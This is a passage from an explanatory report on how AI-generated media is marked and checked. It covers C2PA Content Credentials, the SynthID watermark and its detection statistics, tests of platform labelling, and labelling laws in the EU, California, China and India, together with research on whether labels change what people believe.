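Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their signed record, called a manifest, can list the tool that made a file, when it was made, and any later edits by software that supports the standard. The manifest of one Sora clip included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

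Ordinary metadata, such as the camera model a phone stores with a photograph, can hold similar facts, but anyone can rewrite it. A hash and a digital signature protect a manifest. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short number, which is always the same for the same file but completely different if one pixel changes. OpenAI's software puts the picture's hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Producing the signature requires that key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

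A checking program makes two tests:

1. Does the hash of the picture match the hash in the manifest?
2. Does the signature match the manifest and the signer's public key?

If someone paints a train into the station picture, its hash changes and the first test fails. If they then put the new hash in the manifest, the second test fails because the old signature no longer matches. They could sign the new manifest with another key and pass both tests, but that key's certificate would not name OpenAI.

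The result is therefore only as trustworthy as the signer. Checking software keeps a list of authorities it trusts to issue certificates, and C2PA publishes a register of products that meet its standard. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, warn that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". A valid signature shows only that the signer, whether a newspaper or a propaganda ministry, issued exactly this photograph. The signature also doesn't cover the caption in a post, so the signature on a photograph of an explosion in 2015 would still be valid under a caption about a war in 2026.

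The manifest is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the manifest, and resizing or converting a picture can break or remove it. The reader who receives the screenshot of the station therefore gets no Content Credentials.

### A watermark as a statistical test

The watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. SynthID uses two neural networks, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe in outline. The encoder makes slight changes to the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder examines any picture and produces a score for the presence of the mark. During training, the program edits pictures before the decoder sees them, for example by cropping or compressing them. In simplified form, training tries to:

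minimise: missed marks + false alarms, after random edits

while keeping: visible difference between the original and marked pictures ≤ a small limit

Letting the encoder change the picture more would allow a stronger mark that survived heavier editing, but people might notice it. Hiding more information in the picture involves a similar tradeoff. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a company can use it with any image model.

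A score is not yet an answer. Some genuine photographs score fairly high by chance, and a marked picture can score low after passing through several apps. As with a detector, the company that runs the checker has to choose a threshold that balances missed marks against false alarms. Gowal and colleagues compare each score with those of pictures known to have no mark:

p = (1 + unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all unmarked pictures in the comparison)

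Suppose four of the 9,999 unmarked pictures in the comparison score at least as high as the screenshot of the station. Then p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. If the company accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the program reports a watermark. If 40 unmarked pictures scored that high, p would be 0.41% and the program would not report one. A similar comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for that group. If the score is plausible for both kinds, the program can leave the result undecided.

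#### How well the mark survives ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common edits, including cropping, compression, filters and overlaid text, and set the detection threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the most severe versions of these edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that the decoder detected.

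| Edits | SynthID-O | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of edits, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

When only 1% of a million clips are synthetic, about 16% of the alarms from a detector with 5% error rates are right. A watermark checker with SynthID-O's error rates would do much better on a million pictures, if every generated one had the mark:

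marked pictures found: 10,000 × 99.72% = 9,972

false alarms: 990,000 × 0.1% = 990

share of alarms that are right: 9,972 ÷ (9,972 + 990) ≈ 91%

In practice, many generated pictures have no mark, and the checker would miss all of those.

The error rates come from Google's own test of ordinary edits to still pictures. They don't cover video or deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) has seen Google's checker miss a generated image that someone had photographed on a screen.

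SynthID-O can also hide a 136-bit message, which could identify the company whose model made the picture. After the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, so about 14 were wrong. A checker can find a mark but misread its message, unless the company stores the message with enough redundancy to correct errors.

Google can improve the SynthID decoder at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep the mark they received, so any weakness in an old encoder lasts as long as those pictures do. By October 2026, more than 180 billion images and videos had a SynthID mark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

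### OpenAI's two marks and its checking tool

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. The metadata in Content Credentials can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while SynthID's watermark holds little information but is more likely to survive.

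The company also released a preview of a public tool that checks uploaded images for both marks. It extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July. In November 2026, OpenAI's help page listed this coverage:

- **Images:** Content Credentials and SynthID
- **Audio:** SynthID
- **PDFs from supported tools:** Content Credentials
- **Text:** OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, in ChatGPT in the EU and as an option for developers
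- **Video:** none, because OpenAI has discontinued Sora

Coverage for developers excludes some models that OpenAI plans to retire, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. The public tool doesn't accept text. Text is harder to mark than pictures because a writer often has few words to choose from. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector recognised 69.0% of marked samples in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian before any strengthening of the watermark.

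If the public tool finds a mark, an OpenAI product probably processed the file, but the result doesn't show how much the product changed. A real photograph brightened with ChatGPT can give the same result as a generated image of a flood that never happened. A surviving manifest may give more detail, but neither the manifest nor the SynthID watermark contains the user's name or prompt.

#### Several companies, several checkers

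Google opened its own checking site to the public in early October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts images, video and sound, and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) had also named Apple and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as partners, but neither was on the site's list.

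Meta uses a different watermark and has its own checker, as does TikTok's owner, ByteDance, so a reader with a suspicious picture may have to try several sites. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the non-profit Witness looked for public checkers from 13 companies that generate media. Seven did not appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a checker that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

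### What a reader can conclude

In this table, "valid" means that the hash and signature match and that the checking software trusts the signer.

| Content Credentials | SynthID | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, naming an AI tool | Detected | The tool generated or edited the picture, and nobody has changed the file since its last signature |
| Valid | Not detected | The file is as the signer issued it. The signer could be a camera, a newspaper or an AI tool without SynthID |
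| Missing | Detected | A tool that uses SynthID very likely processed the picture. Its later history is unknown |
| Missing | Not detected | The picture may be genuine or generated |
| Invalid | Either | The record is unreliable, though a detected watermark still counts as evidence of AI processing |

No combination proves that a caption is true. The fourth row is the easiest to misread. Suppose that half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are generated, and that 60% of the generated ones still have a readable mark:

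generated pictures with no readable mark: 500 × 40% = 200

all pictures with no readable mark: 200 + 500 = 700

share of these that are generated: 200 ÷ 700 ≈ 29%

When the mark is missing, the chance that a picture is AI-generated falls from 50% to 29%, which is far from proof that it is genuine. The chance would hardly have fallen if the people who made the pictures had deliberately avoided tools that add marks.

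Young and colleagues want public tools to show only results that meet a stricter standard. They modelled 60 combinations of manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (short codes computed from a file and looked up in a database). Only 20 met the standard, The Decoder reports, and these required either a valid manifest or a watermark that led to a stored copy of one. OpenAI and Google also report a watermark on its own. That is riskier, but fact-checkers relied partly on SynthID watermarks in some copies of the false picture of Nicolás Maduro's arrest, and the stricter standard would have discarded that evidence.

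### What happens when someone posts the file

Most people will never open a checking site, so social platforms have to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025 the Washington Post tested this by uploading a Sora clip with intact Content Credentials to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The Post reported that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

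One clip can't establish a failure rate, but Indicator ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, a standards body for news media, said the platforms had missed so many files because Meta's generator put its AI notice in an ordinary metadata field, while Google's and OpenAI's put theirs in C2PA manifests but used different versions of the standard.

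| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What IPTC found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read manifests but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read Meta's field and OpenAI's manifests but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Did not recognise Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Seemed to read Meta's field but not manifests |

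LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised marks from two of the three companies, which would explain their identical 67% if the test used similar numbers of files from each company. These failures are fairly easy to fix. IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both places. If they did, and platforms read both places and supported each version of the standard, most of the gaps in the table would close.

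The results may now be better. YouTube has since started to label AI-generated videos automatically, even if the uploader doesn't disclose it, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. California and the European Union have also introduced legal requirements to mark AI-generated content.

Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, and a colleague found that labels inform people that content is fake. But if a platform labels only half of its AI-generated videos, people who have learned to rely on the label may trust the other half more than they should. Maurice Jakesch of Bauhaus University in Weimar has warned that inconsistent labelling could affect trust online in unexpected ways.

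### Removal and forgery

Platforms and screenshots can remove manifests by accident, and a forger can easily remove them on purpose. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but Young and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed strong ones almost completely with little damage to the image or sound. They expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints alike. Gowal and colleagues also consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make attacks difficult and expensive.

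Public checkers make these marks harder to protect, because an attacker can use one to test whether tampering has worked. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards before a company opens its checker to everyone. Rijo reports that Google's site has a daily limit and bans automated bulk checks.

A forged mark can do more harm than a missing one. A fake with its watermark removed looks like billions of other unmarked pictures, and a careful reader should not trust a picture just because it has no mark. Adding an AI mark to a genuine photograph of a massacre gives the people responsible a technical reason to call it fake. To make forgery harder, Google ties each watermark to the picture that contains it, so a mark copied from one picture should not work in another. Gowal and colleagues suggest also requiring the picture to match one in a database of pictures the company has generated.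 Such a database is expensive to maintain, and false matches become more common as it grows.

An accurate record can mislead people too. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a case from the Microsoft report in which a genuine photograph is slightly edited with AI. Its credentials truthfully record the use of AI, and someone cites them to cast doubt on the whole scene. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. A reader could then see, for example, that the edit had removed a lamp post but had not changed the bodies in the street. This works only if platforms keep the full manifest.

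### Cameras that sign their photographs

Some cameras can sign each picture they take, which gives the photographer evidence that it is genuine. Young and colleagues list cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon that support C2PA, along with Google's Pixel 10 phone. Google planned to extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to the news aggregator daily.dev.

OpenAI can keep its signing key on its own servers, but a camera that works offline has to store its key inside the device. An owner who wants to cheat has unlimited time alone with the camera, and anyone who extracted the key could sign a generated picture as a photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that such signatures are trustworthy only if the camera protects the key with secure hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates have been able to show how secure the signing device is. Checkers still need to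 explain this to people who have never heard of a signing key.

Even a perfectly secure camera certifies only what it recorded. It would correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

Capture signing could also make unsigned photographs seem suspicious. For years, most people who film an air strike will probably have phones that don't sign video, or will send the file through an app that removes the signature. If newsrooms and courts came to expect a signature, these witnesses would be at a disadvantage. Young and colleagues call for more research and public education so that people don't dismiss genuine media just because it has no provenance record.

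### Privacy

A signature that identifies the signer protects a professional photographer's work but could expose someone who films police violence under a repressive government. Signing under C2PA currently relies on certificates that can identify the signer, and Microsoft has been developing ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. Signing this way protects the witness, but readers can no longer judge the signer's reputation. An anonymous signature could still show that a file came from an approved device, which may be enough for a video of a street.

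Watermarks raise a similar concern because people can't see what they contain. Just 33 bits are enough to give every living person a different number, and SynthID-O has room for 136. OpenAI states that its marks contain no information about users, but a less careful company, or one under government pressure, could use the same method to include such information.

Checking a file can create another record. Google's site deletes an upload after returning the result but keeps a media signature, a kind of file fingerprint, for 24 hours. OpenAI says it doesn't store files that people check unless the law requires it. A journalist with a leaked photograph may still prefer not to send it to either company.

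### Generators that add no mark

Users of an open-weight model can delete its watermarking program. A developer might instead build the watermark into the generation process, but users can alter that too because they have the weights. Better checkers cannot solve this problem, because they cannot detect a watermark in a picture that never had one.

The number of marked pictures is a poor guide to how many deceptive ones a checker would catch. Even if billions of people's holiday cards and product pictures have watermarks, a determined forger can use one of the few tools that don't add them. But many people who spread false pictures are less careful. The man who made the Maduro picture, for example, cropped out only the visible mark.

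## Labelling laws in the European Union, California, China and India

Until recently, companies mostly chose for themselves whether to mark the media their models produced. China made marking compulsory in September 2025, India in February 2026, and California and the European Union in August 2026. The four laws differ mainly in who they apply to. California's so far covers only the companies that run generators, while China's also covers social networks and ordinary users.

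One person might use an assistant to make a video in which a politician seems to announce her resignation, and another might remove the metadata and repost it on a social network. Whether either of them would have broken a labelling law depends on where they are and, in the EU, on why the first person made the video.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains its rules on synthetic media. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must mark its output in a form that software can read and make sure people can check for the mark. Both duties cover the picture and the sound of a talking video. Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system professionally, must tell viewers when content is a deepfake. Viewers must be able to see or hear this notice without special software, so the provider's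 hidden mark isn't enough.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list a generated speech by someone resembling a politician as a deepfake. They also count depictions of people and events that could plausibly exist, which would include the invented newsreaders in many Sora clips. That reading is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which defines deepfakes as resembling "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the definition more narrowly.

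Providers don't have to mark minor edits, such as brightening a photograph or blurring a face, but they must mark edits that clone a voice, replace a face or insert an object that changes the meaning. One editing tool can do all of these things, so its provider has to judge each edit or mark everything.

Deployers must still disclose a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The ordinary disclosure rule applies if the audience could be unsure what kind of work it is, or if the work also informs. Under this test, the American ad in which James Talarico scribbles in a Bible might qualify as satire, but Abdul El-Sayed's fabricated family photograph probably would not.

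A much larger gap is that the duty to disclose does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The man in Spain who made the picture of Nicolás Maduro's arrest to see whether a small account could go viral would apparently have had no duty to label it, even if Article 50 had already applied.

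#### Dates and penalties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems four more months to add marks but did not postpone the deployers' duty.

- 2 August 2026: deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers must mark the output of systems new to the market
- 2 December 2026: providers must also mark the output of older systems
- 2 February 2027: providers that signed the code of practice must make their watermark checkers work together

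Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most deployers. Anyone can complain to these authorities.

### The code of practice

Six independent experts led the drafting of the voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily, but according to the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law.

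In the final text, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that no single mark is yet enough for media that people can spread online. Signatories therefore add both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark to images, sound and video. They also commit to:

- keep recognised metadata on files that users upload for editing
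- forbid users, in their terms, to remove metadata deliberately
- offer a free checker that reports which kind of mark it found
- let people download a signed copy of the result, with the time and the file's hash

In a dispute, a politician's lawyer could use the signed result to prove what the checker reported on a given day, even if the company later changed it. Detectors that work without marks remain optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the law's standards, which is consistent with the detectors' poor results on unfamiliar generators.

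The code's rules for deployers cover the design and position of visible labels. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, viewers must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking on anything. The code offers three optional EU icons, for fully generated content, for modified content and for general use. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice.

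The first draft of the code would have required deployers to distinguish fully generated content from AI-assisted content, but the final version does not. A European label can therefore be as vague as the American notice that an ad was created "in whole or in part" with AI.

The February deadline should help readers who now have to try several companies' checkers. Signatories can, for example, build a shared checker or add a readable signpost to each file showing which checker to use. For metadata, the code encourages fuller provenance records, which IPTC (2026) takes to mean C2PA (the standard behind Content Credentials) and a related standard.

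### California's AI Transparency Act

A later law postponed the start of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) from January to 2 August 2026. The act covers companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool for checking files.

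According to TrustArc, a company that sells compliance services, the hidden disclosure contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Users choose whether to include the visible label, so someone who makes the politician's video without it doesn't break this Act, though other laws, such as those on defamation, may apply.

A company that licenses its model to another business must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the business has disabled the disclosures. Each violation costs $5,000, and TechInformed reports that each day counts separately. For one continuing violation, that makes:

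365 × $5,000 = $1.825 million a year

For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €3 billion. California's penalty could grow if a court counted every unmarked video as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for that penalty, so the politician cannot.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which postponed the Act, also extended it to other businesses. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in users' posts and show viewers what they find. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that sites hosting generative AI systems may not distribute ones that fail to comply. The requirements for makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices start in 2028. Consumer Reports supported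 the bill and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*.

The platform duty covers provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's own watermark may not. If it doesn't, a platform could ignore the watermark that remains in the politician's video after someone removes the metadata.

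### China's visible and embedded labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other authorities, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on realistic synthetic video, both on the opening frame and near the player. An accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the text to be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side in height and to stay on screen for at least two seconds. On a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide, the letters would be at least 54 pixels high. A two-second label would be visible for about 13% of a 15-second clip.

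The embedded label goes in the file's metadata. It records that the content is synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Social networks must check the metadata of what users post, and their notice to viewers depends on the evidence:

| What the network finds | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| An embedded label | The content is AI-generated |
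| No embedded label, but a declaration by the user | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

These grades are more accurate than a single label would be, because a user's statement and a detection tool's result are weaker evidence than a record in the file. But marking genuine footage as suspected AI-generated content could help someone who wants to dismiss it as fake.

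Users must declare synthetic content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. A user can ask the company that runs the generator for a copy without the visible label. The company must first explain the user's duties, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

### India's labels and removal times

India amended its rules for online intermediaries, which include social networks, on 10 February 2026. The changes took effect ten days later and cover sound, pictures and video that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. Routine editing in good faith is exempt.

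Intermediaries that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that figure. An assistant's owner could argue that it is not an intermediary, because it makes the video with its own model instead of carrying someone else's video.

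Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. A network that knowingly tolerates violations risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

The amendments also shortened the time allowed for removing unlawful material, whether or not AI made it:

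- after a court order or government notice: 3 hours, down from 36
- after a complaint about intimate images or impersonation, including altered pictures of the person: 2 hours, down from 24

The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images. In India, a politician impersonated in a video could complain, and the social network would have two hours to act, even if the video carried an AI label.

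### Who broke which duty

Suppose the assistant has millions of users and added metadata and a watermark to the video, but no visible label. The person who made it posted it without declaring that it was AI-generated or adding a label. The table shows how the four labelling laws alone would apply in December 2026.

| | Assistant's company | Maker | Person who stripped and reposted it | Social network |
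|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No breach if its marks are robust enough | Breach only if acting professionally | No breach of Article 50, but perhaps of the assistant's terms | No breach of Article 50 |
| California | No breach if it offered a visible label | No duty | No duty | No duty until 2027 |
| China | Breach, unless the maker asked for an unlabelled copy and the company followed the procedure | Breach | Breach, if the removal was malicious | Breach if it skipped the checks |
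| India | Breach, if the company counts as an intermediary | No direct duty, but the network must ask for a declaration | The same | Breach if it failed to seek or check a declaration, or missed a removal deadline |

In the EU, the network is not a deployer because it only distributes the video. The Commission strongly encourages networks to preserve marks, and very large networks also have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

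These breaches are hard to prove. If the watermark survives, the company's checker can link the clip to its product. But missing metadata doesn't prove that anyone removed it deliberately, since an ordinary upload can also strip it. To prove deliberate removal, an investigator would need an earlier copy and evidence of what the second person did with it.

A watermark need not identify who made the video. The European Commission wants companies to avoid processing information about a file's creator when they mark or check it. To find the maker, an authority would need account records from the assistant or the network, and might then have to prove that an anonymous account belonged to a campaign and not to a private person making a joke. The unique identifier required in California could help a company find its own record of the video, unless the identifier was only in the metadata.

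China's rules make it easier to trace who made an image or video. The company has a record of any user who asked for an unlabelled copy, and Chinese networks must verify their users' identities. The same records could also expose someone who made a satirical video about an official.

### Compliance so far

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the providers. The list does not include ByteDance, Runway, Lightricks or SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which makes Grok. These companies can comply in other ways, but must explain how and can expect more requests for information.

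*Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision to sign as a continuation of labelling work that Meta announced in February 2024. But two years later, Meta's Instagram had the worst result in Indicator's labelling test. Better marks will not help Instagram's users much until the platform reads them, which the code encourages but does not require. It is too early to judge the marking duty, because older generators had to comply only from 2 December.

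The Brennan Center found that most chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images after California's Act took effect. That doesn't prove a violation, because a company may offer its checking tool separately. Google also didn't necessarily break the law when it dropped the visible watermark that Ahmed had seen on Gemini's images in the spring, as long as users could still add a label. Indicator couldn't find a public checker from seven of 13 companies, which is closer to evidence of a breach, though some of the seven may have too few users for the Act to apply.

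In February 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These totals reflect enforcement activity more than compliance, because they don't include how many unlabelled posts remained or how many genuine posts were removed by mistake.

### Whether labels change what people believe

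In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims accompanying the images. However, labels that stated only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Laws that require a notice that an image is AI-generated therefore seem likely to reduce belief in misleading posts more than they reduce the spread of those posts.

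A label that makes people believe a claim less is useful only if the claim is false. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi (2024) with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, labelling headlines as AI-generated made people trust them less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Labelling headlines as false reduced trust about three times as much. A charity that illustrates a true report with a labelled AI video may therefore lose some credibility.

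A label may also fail to undo the impression a video makes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many viewers who were specifically warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession, including some who believed the warning. The politician's supporters could accept that the clip is synthetic and still suspect that she is about to resign.

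#### Unlabelled fakes

The danger that unlabelled fakes will seem genuine has support from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group that saw warnings, the share fell to 16.1% for false headlines with a warning but rose to 36.2% for those without one. If these rates held however many headlines had a warning, the break-even point would be:

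(36.2 − 29.8) ÷ (36.2 − 16.1) ≈ 32%

Below that point, the extra sharing of unmarked falsehoods would outweigh the reduced sharing of marked ones. In Indicator's October 2025 test, platforms labelled roughly that share of the AI-generated posts. The comparison is only suggestive, because a warning that a claim is false is stronger than a notice that AI made a picture, and people would probably read less into a missing label if they rarely saw one. Still, it shows why partial compliance is a problem and why enforcement should concentrate on the platforms where people see the posts.

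### Objections about speech and open-weight models

Labelling requirements can burden lawful speech, which was one reason a judge struck down California's earlier election deepfake law. The state's AI Transparency Act mostly avoids this problem by requiring companies to offer a visible label and letting users decide whether to apply it. The EU reduces the burden on satirists and exempts private individuals, but the exemption also protects individuals who set out to deceive.

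India's deadlines raise a more serious objection. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argues that platforms cannot review material properly in so little time and will remove lawful posts. A two-hour deadline may be reasonable for a nude deepfake, since copies spread quickly and reviewers can usually recognize the problem from the picture alone. A disputed video of a minister may need more time because someone has to find out whether it is genuine, and a hasty removal could suppress real evidence.

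Open-weight models limit the reach of all four laws. In the EU, the marking duty still applies to a complete AI system released under an open-source licence, but Article 50 does not cover a model released on its own. A company that builds an app on such a model becomes a provider and has to mark the output. Someone who runs the model at home for private purposes does not. The code asks open-source signatories only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata.

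California will put pressure on the sites where people download AI generators, which is more practical than pursuing every user. A site can remove a generator that adds no disclosure, but it can't delete copies people already have. The rule could also keep harmless experimental generators off those sites if their developers lack the time or money to add disclosures.
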